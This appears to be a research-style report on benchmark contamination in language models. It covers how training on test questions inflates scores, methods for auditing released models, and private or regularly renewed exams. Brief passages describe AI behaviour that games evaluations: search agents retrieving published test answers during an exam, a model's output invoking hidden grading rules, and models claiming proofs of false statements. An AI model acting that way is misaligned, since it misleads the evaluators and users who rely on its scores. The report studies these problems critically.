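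For Olmo 3, part of that second gain came from the comparison model getting worse during training. The rate is also hypothetical for MuSR, because the researchers found no reworded MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data. But if practice on some questions raises scores on the rest, holding back part of a benchmark will not reveal the advantage.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this problem without any leaked questions. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test's type of task during training, and they do not consider it cheating. It includes benchmark-targeted training, adding general question-and-answer material, and choosing the mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

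They compared 56 base models, which had no separate post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention such practices, so the researchers divided the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the pretraining compute, and c is the log of the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

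The researchers then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the groups shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both tests.

As a check, the researchers gave only some of the older models a shorter course of this training. Those models then outscored the other older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. After all the older models received the full training, the gap between them disappeared again.

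#### Why this is not contamination

The older models caught up on MMLU after training on other questions, which should not have happened if the newer models did better because they had memorized MMLU's questions. Changing the answer format to a cloze test gave further evidence. In this format, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation, so the model does not have to pick a letter.

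In the cloze format, the newer models' advantage on MMLU fell from 6.8 to 0.8 points. On ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the newer models had no significant advantage in the usual cloze format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers turned both into lettered multiple-choice tests. The newer models were better at answering lettered questions but did not necessarily know more.

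New questions of the same type would not remove this advantage. Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers on a four-option exam. The first has practised the format, so it gets all of those right and guesses a quarter of the other 40%, scoring 70%. The second can turn only two thirds of its knowledge into the right letter, so it gets 40% right and guesses a quarter of the remaining 60%, scoring 55%. On a new exam with the same format and difficulty, they would again score 70% and 55%. Neither model would show a robustness gap, even though the 15-point difference comes entirely from practice with the format.

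#### What the correction removes

Equal training also changed comparisons between model families. Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2, and Pythia, an older family, had scored no better than guessing. After the same training, all three improved at about the same rate with more computing. The gain since November 2023 in the best accuracy available for a given amount of computing was about one-sixth of what it had seemed.

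The correction may also remove real differences between models. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches some mathematics as well as the form of the test. If newer models had already learned that mathematics during pretraining, their original lead on GSM8K reflected a skill useful to users. For MMLU, the format experiments support the narrower explanation that newer models were more familiar with the form of the test, but there was no comparable experiment for GSM8K.

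Giving models the same training before testing them shows what they can do after that preparation, which is useful to a developer choosing a base model to adapt. Someone who will use a model as it is needs to know how it performs without that training. Outsiders also cannot use this method on a closed model unless its developer lets them train it.

### From research models to frontier models

Most of these effects probably have the same direction in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. More repetitions and later exposure should raise scores more, while more new text should reduce the effect. Exact thresholds, such as 100 copies of MATH, are unlikely to carry over because larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions but also train on far more of it. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 2,200 times as many as the largest model trained by Schaeffer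 and colleagues. A single copy of MATH would therefore be a correspondingly smaller share of Llama 3's training text.

The small models also had little or no ability on the tests they memorized. A frontier model could learn a method from a leaked solution, which the smallest models could not do. But if it could already solve most of the questions, its score would have little room to rise.

The experiments on forgetting give the least reassurance about test questions seen in post-training, because the model then trains on little further text that could make it forget them. Yang, Spiesberger and their colleagues measured gains from post-training on test questions, but only in models with at most 13 billion parameters. None of these experiments added test questions to the long runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that developers now use for reasoning models.

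## Audits of released models for exposure to test questions

Training experiments show how much exposure to test questions can raise a score, but not whether a particular model had that exposure. To find out, auditors search a released model's training data for the questions or test the model for signs that it was trained on them. The methods they can use depend on what the developer has published. A few developers release their training data. Many more release the model itself, which lets anyone compute the probability it assigns to each token of a text. Closed models often return only written answers.

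| Method | Access needed | Sign of exposure | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training data | A long piece of the question is in the data | Misses reworded copies |
| Likelihood | Token probabilities | The question is unusually probable | Simple or common text is also probable |
| Question order | Token probabilities | The published order is more probable than others | Misses questions seen in another order |
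| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Other questions from the test make a question less probable | Reacts to similar material too |
| Completion | Written output | The model supplies missing text word for word | Some missing text is easy to guess |

### Searching the training data

A text-overlap search checks the training data for long runs of words from each test question. The rules for a match vary. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, counts a question as overlapping if the data contain the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. The search ignores the answer options because a different order or format could hide a match, so it also flags questions that appear in the data without their answers.

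Public collections of training text contain many test questions. *Dolma* (2024) describes a collection of three trillion tokens and reports that it contains over 90% of HumanEval, a test of 164 short Python problems. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, found MedQA test questions in widely used collections, including Dolma. When they swapped brand and generic drug names in questions from MedQA and a similar exam, models' scores fell by 1% to 10%. They suggest contamination as a possible cause, but a model may also have learned more about a drug under one name than the other.

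In *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, researchers used an overlap search to clean 30,058 examples for further training of a medical model. They removed 4,015 that matched a test question or shared 13 words in a row with one. Only 188 were exact copies, so a search for whole questions would have missed the other 95%. Cleaning the new examples could not undo any exposure during the model's original training.

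An overlap search also does not show how much the matching questions raised a score. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* found signs of leakage in about 25% of the questions for MedGemma 27B and 12% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models were less accurate on 200 questions without such signs, but this may be because the flagged questions were easier. In *MedPsy* (2026), removing questions that overlapped with one developer's training data lowered the scores of several other developers' models by similar amounts on the health subjects of MMLU. Auditors should therefore check how models without the suspected exposure score on the same questions.

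### Reworded GPQA questions in an open model

In July 2026, outsiders looking through the published training data for Soofi S, an open model for German and English that a German consortium had released, found leaked test questions that the developers had missed. One of the training datasets was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, which is a form of benchmark-targeted training. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the dataset also contained reworded GPQA test questions, including some from the Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

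GPQA's test questions got into the training data because of a misleading label. GPQA has no practice questions, and its only set on Hugging Face carries the site's default label, "train". The consortium's program selected data by label, so it included the test questions. Three other benchmarks got into the data in a similar way, but the consortium had not published scores on them.

The developers had tracked GPQA Diamond scores during the later part of training, which included this dataset. The score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, which did not look suspicious because the rise was gradual and HumanEval rose by 18.3 points over the same period. Droste and colleagues report no comparison model trained without the leaked questions, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point rise came from those questions. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026),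 the model originally scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than an Nvidia model with the same architecture, and this lead was credited to the consortium's choice of training data.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all the models in its comparison. It now checks each dataset against a list of approved training sets, which would have prevented this leak. It also searches for overlapping runs of words, but that might not have prevented the leak, since Yang and colleagues had found that reworded questions can get past such a filter.

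The Decoder also reports that Ellamind confirmed the model's results on private test data. This is useful evidence about the other scores, though Ellamind is a member of the project's consortium.

### Testing probabilities

#### Likelihood

A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, so an unusually low loss on test questions may indicate exposure. But simple sentences and common phrases also have a low loss. Two common tests are meant to correct for this. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens in a text, because even plain text normally contains a few surprising words. The zlib ratio compares the loss with the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well and is easy to predict.

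Neither correction solves the problem that arose with GSM1k: a question may also be probable because the model has seen many like it.

#### Question order

Benchmarks usually come as a file with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it. An auditor computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. If r of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

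p = (r + 1)/(m + 1)

If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to any of 99 random orders, p is 0.01. A model without exposure would produce this result only one time in 100. The comparison uses the same questions throughout, so the result doesn't depend on how easy they are to predict, as it would in a simple likelihood test.

The test can give a false alarm if the published order is not arbitrary, for instance because the questions go from easy to hard or one refers to another. It can also miss a model that was trained on the questions one at a time or in a different order. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applies tests of this kind to five open models that can process medical images.

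#### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a method called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It relies on the fact that examples in a prompt normally help a model predict similar text. If the model already knows a dataset, another example from it adds little and may disturb the memorized sequence of words. The method works as follows:

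1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in one question.
2. Put another question from the same test in front of it and compute the average again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second. A negative difference means the extra question made the model less confident.
4. Repeat this for every question. The CoDeC score is the share of questions with a negative difference.

If the extra question lowers the model's confidence on 450 of 500 questions, the score is 90%.

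Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data. They measured how often a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 99.9% for CoDeC, 89.6% for the zlib ratio, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain loss.

This comparison was probably easier than a real audit. The known training data included large collections such as scientific papers, while the unseen data included recent benchmarks and news. A small benchmark that appears once among trillions of tokens should be harder to detect. In a more direct check, the researchers further trained four models on chosen datasets, and the scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

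CoDeC's main weakness is that it also gives high scores to material similar to the training data. A model trained on part of MMLU got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore cannot distinguish contamination from training aimed at a benchmark, and Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a test was in the training data. Datasets with very varied content can also score near 50% without exposure. A score is more informative if it is much higher than other models' scores on the same test.

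### Asking a model to complete a question

Auditors often can't see a closed model's probabilities, but they can still show it the beginning of a question and ask for the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, and on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each model completed a problem word for word after seeing 80%, 60% or 40% of it.

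| Test | Qwen, 80% shown | Qwen, 60% | Qwen, 40% | Llama, 80% shown | Llama, 60% | Llama, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen model, so they serve as controls. Qwen could complete a few of their problems when only the last 20% was missing, so some endings are easy to guess. When 40% or more was missing, it completed none. Its results on MATH-500 are therefore very strong evidence that the problems were in its training data.

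Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Most of these problems cannot be solved from the part shown. One prompt contained no number except 1, and Qwen supplied the rest of the question, a worked solution and the correct answer, 7.

This contamination had already misled research on training methods. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 scores even when it rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. But part of the gain on MATH-500 came from learning the answer format, and the new problems, which were long arithmetic expressions, differ from competition problems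 in other ways besides being new. The completion results don't depend on whether the explanation for the random rewards is correct.

#### Guessing hidden words and options

Other tests hide a small part of a question instead of its ending. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared this kind of test with a web search on the same 513 MMLU questions. The search found a substantial part of the question together with its answer for 13.8% of them. When the test hid a wrong option or a word of the question, six models reproduced enough of the missing text for it to flag 72.5% of the questions on average.

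The second figure is weaker evidence of memorization than they claim. They compare it with a random guess, which would almost never find the right word. That is the wrong comparison because language models learn to predict missing words from context. Wrong options can be predictable too. For example, if three options are "10", "20" and "40", the fourth may well be "30". The study needed a control set of new questions, as in the Qwen test.

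Its result for DeepSeek-R1 is also doubtful. The model never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly, but 76.6% of its replies shared at least half of their words with the hidden option. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a special kind of memorization, but more likely the marking program misread the model's long replies. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions in their study, which is close to guessing.

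### Models that recite the next test questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported more direct evidence from four open base models. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question. The researchers switched off the usual signals that end an answer, so each model kept writing until it reached a length limit. Some models answered the question and then wrote out other questions from the same test.

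A test question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with its options or passage and the correct answer. The reproduced text could differ in capital letters and spacing, but a paraphrase or an equivalent program did not count. The researchers excluded the question they had asked and the solved examples, so no leaked question could have been copied from the prompt. The table shows the share of each test that leaked.

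| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Baidu's ERNIE often reproduced questions in the order of the test file. After one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test file exactly. On GSM8K, it also included the worked solutions. Both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo copied the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval problem. These matches are hard to explain unless the models had trained on the test questions.

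WinoGrande is an exception. Its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "easier" and "harder", so a model given one can write the other without having been trained on it. All four models had similar match rates on this test, and Qin and colleagues do not treat the matches as evidence of a leak.

They also repeated two earlier studies of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. After small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. On another set of tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output referred to apparent rules from the hidden marking scheme in 9 of 63 attempts, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

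This evidence is weaker than the recited questions, because the altered tasks may be harder and a language model judged what counted as a hidden rule. A model can also guess some rules. In one music task, Kimi listed the hidden limits for four singing voices, but textbooks give conventional ranges for those voices.

### What the adjusted score measures

Qin and colleagues then calculated what they call the Anti-Hack score by counting every leaked question as wrong and leaving the total number of questions unchanged. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, taking it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and that of Tencent's Hy3 by 1.3.

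The adjusted score is a conservative bound because leaked questions earn no credit, even if the model could have solved them without having seen them. The clean score lies between the adjusted and original scores if exposure never makes a model worse and the audit finds every question that exposure helped with. For ERNIE, this range is nearly 17 points wide.

A better guess at the clean score is the model's accuracy on the questions it did not recite, which is the adjusted score divided by the share of questions that did not leak. The table gives this accuracy for ERNIE, with DeepSeek's original score for comparison, all in percent.

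| Test | ERNIE, original | ERNIE, adjusted | ERNIE, questions not recited | DeepSeek, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86.5 | 84.2 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 50.9 |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE got 71 of the 73 unrecited questions right, so its adjusted score of 14.2% clearly does not mean that it would fail most of the test without exposure. The leak may have mattered more on GPQA, where ERNIE answered 76% of the recited questions correctly but 50% of the others. Without the leak, its GPQA score might have been about 9 points lower, level with DeepSeek's.

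These estimates are rough because the recited questions may have been easier, and ERNIE may also have seen the other questions. Comparing DeepSeek's accuracy on the same two groups would show whether the recited GPQA questions were easier. Until someone makes that comparison across the benchmarks, ERNIE's fall to last place does not show that it is the weakest of the four models.

The adjustment can also be too lenient, because a model keeps credit for leaked questions that the audit misses. HumanEval+ has nearly the same problems as HumanEval but marks answers more thoroughly. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because its answers to the rest did not match the reference programs. Its adjusted score is therefore 78.7% on HumanEval+ but 3.7% on HumanEval. If reproducing the question is enough to count as a leak, ERNIE's HumanEval+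 score falls to 1.2% and its overall average to 60.9.

The adjustment is slightly too strict for DeepSeek, because about a third of the model's 1.5-point loss comes from WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of exposure.

### When an audit finds nothing

Further training can hide the signs that these methods detect. Developers train chat models to stop after answering, so the method that detected ERNIE's exposure to test questions may detect nothing in a chat version of the same model. Post-training also changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, which can weaken the likelihood, question-order and CoDeC tests.

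In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, the benefit of exposure to test questions faded along with its traces. When this happens, failing to detect the exposure does little harm. A missed leak matters more when the model can no longer reproduce a question but retains its answer or the method for solving it. Traces can also persist, and *Small aggregate accuracy changes* cites evidence that medical models can still have benchmark questions memorized after further training.

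Some studies nevertheless treat a negative result as proof that a test is new to a model. *MedFact* (2025) gave models the first half of Chinese medical texts and compared their continuations with the real second halves. It found almost no overlap and concluded that the models had not seen the benchmark. But this check could only detect text that a model had memorized nearly word for word, so a model trained on reworded questions, such as Soofi S, could easily pass it.

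*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could reproduce a hidden wrong option for only 3% to 6% of MedQA questions, and concluded that the test was unlikely to be in their training data. Yet Gallifant and colleagues found MedQA questions in public training collections. Both findings can be true, because the two models may not have trained on those collections. But a model can also train on a question without remembering its wrong options, so the low reproduction rate doesn't rule out exposure.

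Qin and colleagues found that none of the four models recited a complete MATH-500 problem with its answer. They too note that this does not show that the models' training data were free of MATH-500. ERNIE had the highest MATH-500 score of the four, 74.6%, and reproduced the text of 2% of the problems, but without the exact reference answers.

A negative result means more if the same method can detect a known exposure in the same model. Auditors can check this by training a copy of an open model on a few test questions, continuing with ordinary training, and running the detector again. If the detector no longer finds those questions, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen them.

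## Private and regularly renewed exams in practice

An audit can seldom prove that a model never saw a test, so test maintainers also try to keep questions out of training data. Some never publish their questions, much as the institute behind the German medical exams restricts access to its exam papers. Others publish their questions but release new ones faster than developers can train on the old ones.

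### MMLU-CF: a closed test with an open companion

*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents Microsoft's successor to MMLU, which has 20,000 four-option questions. Half of the questions are public. Microsoft keeps the other half secret and runs models on it for developers who ask.

The researchers extracted 2.7 million questions from public web pages. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the questions left after cleaning, and three language models checked a sample of 50,000 for quality. The researchers then reworded the questions they kept, shuffled the options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They divided the resulting questions into two halves with similar subjects and difficulty.

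If developers train on the open half of the questions, their models should score higher on it than on the closed half. Before publication, the largest gap among 44 models given five solved examples in the prompt was 1.5 points. Chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 1.4 points for most models, so the halves seem equally hard. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both. A model with that score would have to memorize nearly 500 of the 10,000 open questions before the gap clearly exceeded chance.

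The comparison cannot reveal exposure that raises scores equally on both halves. All the questions come from public websites, so a model may have trained on the original version of a closed question. The experiments with paraphrased test questions showed that rewording does not reliably remove the benefit of that exposure.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU, 14.6 points more than on MMLU-CF. Very little of this difference is evidence that GPT-4o had memorized MMLU. The researchers had deliberately chosen harder questions for MMLU-CF, so a lower score was expected, and GPT-4o scored 79.8% on them before any rewriting. Rewording lowered the score by 1.2 points and shuffling by another 0.7. The "none of the other choices" option accounted for the remaining 4.5 points, but it makes questions harder even without contamination.

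### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Newly written questions have no public originals that a model may have seen in training. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe a test of expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They published 2,500 questions after removing those that were easy to answer with a web search. They also kept one private set and made a second from late submissions. Scale Labs describes the first as a way to periodically measure overfitting to the public questions.

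Late submissions may be harder or easier than the public questions, so a gap in scores between the two sets would not necessarily indicate overfitting.

FrontierMath is a private test of about 300 mathematics problems from Epoch AI, but OpenAI paid for the problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to about 50 problems and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the test.

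A developer that agrees not to train on a test can still adaptively overfit to it. The withheld solutions give some protection, but 50 problems are too few for a precise check. The standard error for a model that scores 25% on them is about 6 points, so a comparison with the other 250 problems would detect only a gap of roughly 13 points or more.

### Renewed tests: LiveBench and MathArena

LiveBench takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and its maintainers update them frequently. Zhao and colleagues accept that this keeps contamination low but object to the cost of repeatedly testing models on new questions.

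MathArena started in 2025 with recent mathematics competitions, including the AIME papers discussed earlier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena team has since turned it into a continuing programme that drops tests once they stop being informative. The team still actively maintains only one of the original tests, Project Euler. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT papers of 2026, so these exams are now useful mainly for comparing smaller models.

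The team finds new questions in several ways:

- **Project Euler.** Each week, the team adds the website's latest problem. The site does not publish its answers, so the researchers submit the models' answers to find out whether they are right. They keep the correct ones to themselves, as the site's rules require.
- **Apex.** The team searched the 2025 competitions for problems that four leading models failed in all four attempts, and found 12. Another 48, which at least one of the models solved at least once, form the Apex Shortlist.
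- **ArXivMath.** Each month, a language model drafts questions from the abstracts of new mathematics papers and checks that earlier work does not already give the answer. A researcher then reviews them.

The team assembled Apex in August 2025 entirely from problems that leading models could not solve. By the following spring, about eight months later, the best model scored 80% on it and 94% on the Shortlist. Choosing problems this way also puts the four original models at a disadvantage, since some of their failures were probably bad luck.

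#### Putting different tests on one scale

Frequent replacement makes it hard to compare an old model with a new one, because they may never have taken the same test. MathArena deals with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

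p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If α is 1, a model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3.

Suppose model A took last year's test and this year's, while model B took only this year's. A's results show how much harder the new questions are. B's results on the new questions give its ability on the same scale, and the formula predicts how B would have done on last year's test. The MathArena team fills in missing results this way and averages the predicted chances of a correct answer over all questions. It puts the best model's average at 84%, up from 45% in May 2025.

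The formula gives each model a single ability, so a model that is better on one question should be better on all of them, but real results don't always follow this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on problems with a final answer, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 72.5%. But on BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove false statements and gives credit for not claiming a proof, Claude scored 4.5% and Kimi 13.7%. The team reports that its averages barely depend on the details of the statistical model, but an average can still hide differences like this one. Leaked questions would also distort the estimates, because the formula would overestimate the ability of a model that had memorized one test, and therefore its scores on the others.

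### Whether private tests last longer

In their study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark and divided it by its standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is

e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap between the five models, and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than chance would likely produce.

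Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions, n, with its square root in the standard error so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. This greatly affects some benchmarks, such as MATH-500, where the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. Their method gives it a saturation index of 0.92, or "very high", while the ordinary standard error would give about 0.14, or "low". Across all the benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories under both methods, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar.

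The comparison of public and private tests is also weak because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true share among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study looked at each benchmark at only one point in time, so it did not directly measure how quickly private tests saturate.

A larger sample with the same result would still be weak evidence about contamination, because the index measures only how close the top scores are. Scores on a private test may bunch together near the top without any leak if every developer makes real progress. If only one developer trains on a public test, its model may pull ahead, which lowers the index. Secret questions can therefore prevent leaks from inflating scores even if they do not keep the test useful for ranking the best models.

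Regularly renewed exams have the same limitation. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 because its top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since the models were hard to tell apart but still missed about a fifth of the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the top five were 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22.

Across the 60 benchmarks, larger tests were less saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those from the previous two years), but this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

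### How private questions still get out

#### Questions on a developer's servers

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send it the questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that the developer can store these questions and later train on them, perhaps by accident. This is less of a problem in school exams because pupils remember only part of what they read. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer could pay experts or use a stronger model to answer the stored questions.

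Zhao and colleagues used Gemini and Claude to check the MMLU-CF questions, so outside companies received the closed half, in its original wording, before it became a test. Evaluators can avoid this exposure for open models by running them on their own computers. For closed models, the safest course is to treat a question as used once a model has answered it, which makes a private test nearly as expensive as a renewed one.

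#### Many private attempts, one published score

A developer can also gain an advantage without seeing any questions in advance. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. Users write their own prompts, so there is no fixed exam to memorize. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that favoured developers could choose which results to make public. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

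This is the selection problem described in the section on statistical theory. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model on a private exam of 500 questions and only the best score is published, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could appear to score about 74%. The exam's keeper can prevent this by publishing every result.

#### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can look up a published question during the exam, even if the question was not in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, found that for about 3% of the questions on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, search agents came across copies of the test with answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

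Blocking one site does not remove copies elsewhere. The MathArena team gives models no tools on ArXivMath, because the papers that contain the answers are public. The team acknowledges that this makes the test less realistic, since people often use models with web search. A private test can allow searching because there is no public copy to find, but a model may send parts of a question to the search engine and so disclose them to another company.

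### Checking an answer key that nobody can see

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a test. Phan and colleagues estimate the expert disagreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If every disagreement meant that the answer key was wrong, a model that was always right would score only about 85%. A much higher score would then suggest that the model had seen the key or made the same mistakes as the question writers.

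Programming tests can have similar faults. Akhtar and colleagues cite the case of SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models repair software. OpenAI looked at tasks that models often failed and found that many of the marking programs rejected working solutions. Such faults are easier to find when anyone can inspect the tasks.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answers and marking rules private while publishing an account of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, an American college admission test. The College Board keeps current SAT questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

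One argument for secrecy comes from economics. If developers don't know how much each skill will count towards the score, they have a reason to work on all of them instead of only the most heavily weighted ones. Hiding the questions but announcing the format and subjects doesn't create this incentive, so training for the benchmark would still be worthwhile.

Publishing a test's design does not solve the problem of errors in the answer key, because the key stays private. Truong and colleagues also warn that an organization that runs a private test and sells services to developers may shape the test to suit its clients, and a published design would not necessarily reveal this.

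Outside experts could instead check a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement. If they checked 200 questions and found errors in 15%, they could estimate the overall error rate to within about 5 percentage points. MMLU-CF allows a simpler check. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the open half, and the closed half should contain about as many because it went through the same process. Neither method identifies the mistakes that remain in the closed questions.

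### Publishing questions that models cannot train on

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue that neither private nor renewed tests are good enough, because private tests make independent checking harder, and renewed tests take constant work and make it difficult to track progress over time. They propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but cannot learn from.

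When a language model reads a question, it converts each token into lists of numbers and stores some of them, called keys and values, so that it does not have to process the same tokens again. To begin its answer, the model needs only these and one more list of numbers for the last token. Training normally requires the text, because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Test keepers would therefore publish the numbers and the correct answer, but not the wording of the question.

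Al-Lawati and colleagues set three requirements for such a dataset:

- Recovering the original text must be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile.
- A model must give about the same answers from the numbers as from the text.
- Evaluators must be able to convert the numbers for use with other models.

The third requirement is necessary because one model can't directly use another's internal numbers. Keepers would prepare the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would translate the numbers for the model they want to test. Some earlier work suggests this could be possible, since researchers have joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a simple connecting layer with little loss of performance. But an exam needs more precision. If translation lowered some models' scores by two or three points and didn't affect others, the error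 would be as large as many of the contamination effects the method is supposed to prevent. The main translation technique that Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest was also designed for a different purpose, moving adapters between models.

The first two requirements are hard to reconcile. If a model can use the stored numbers to answer a question, someone can load the same numbers and ask the model to repeat the question word for word. Someone could also recover the question more directly, because in a standard language model the first layer's keys and values for a token depend only on that token and its position. Anyone with the anchor model could compute them for every token in its vocabulary and match them against the stored numbers to reveal the whole question. Keepers could not simply withhold the anchor model, because evaluators need its parameters for the translation.

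An outside evaluator would also need the developer's help to give a closed model this kind of exam, because developers normally accept text, images or other ordinary input, not another model's internal numbers.

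## Whether robust exam scores predict performance on other tasks

A model whose score holds up on new exam years, altered questions and private tests can answer exam questions of that kind. Developers and journalists usually want to claim more, such as that the model can reason or knows medicine. Psychologists face the same problem when they use a questionnaire to measure a personality trait. They ask whether the test has construct validity, meaning that its scores are good evidence about the ability or trait it is meant to measure.

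### What exams leave out

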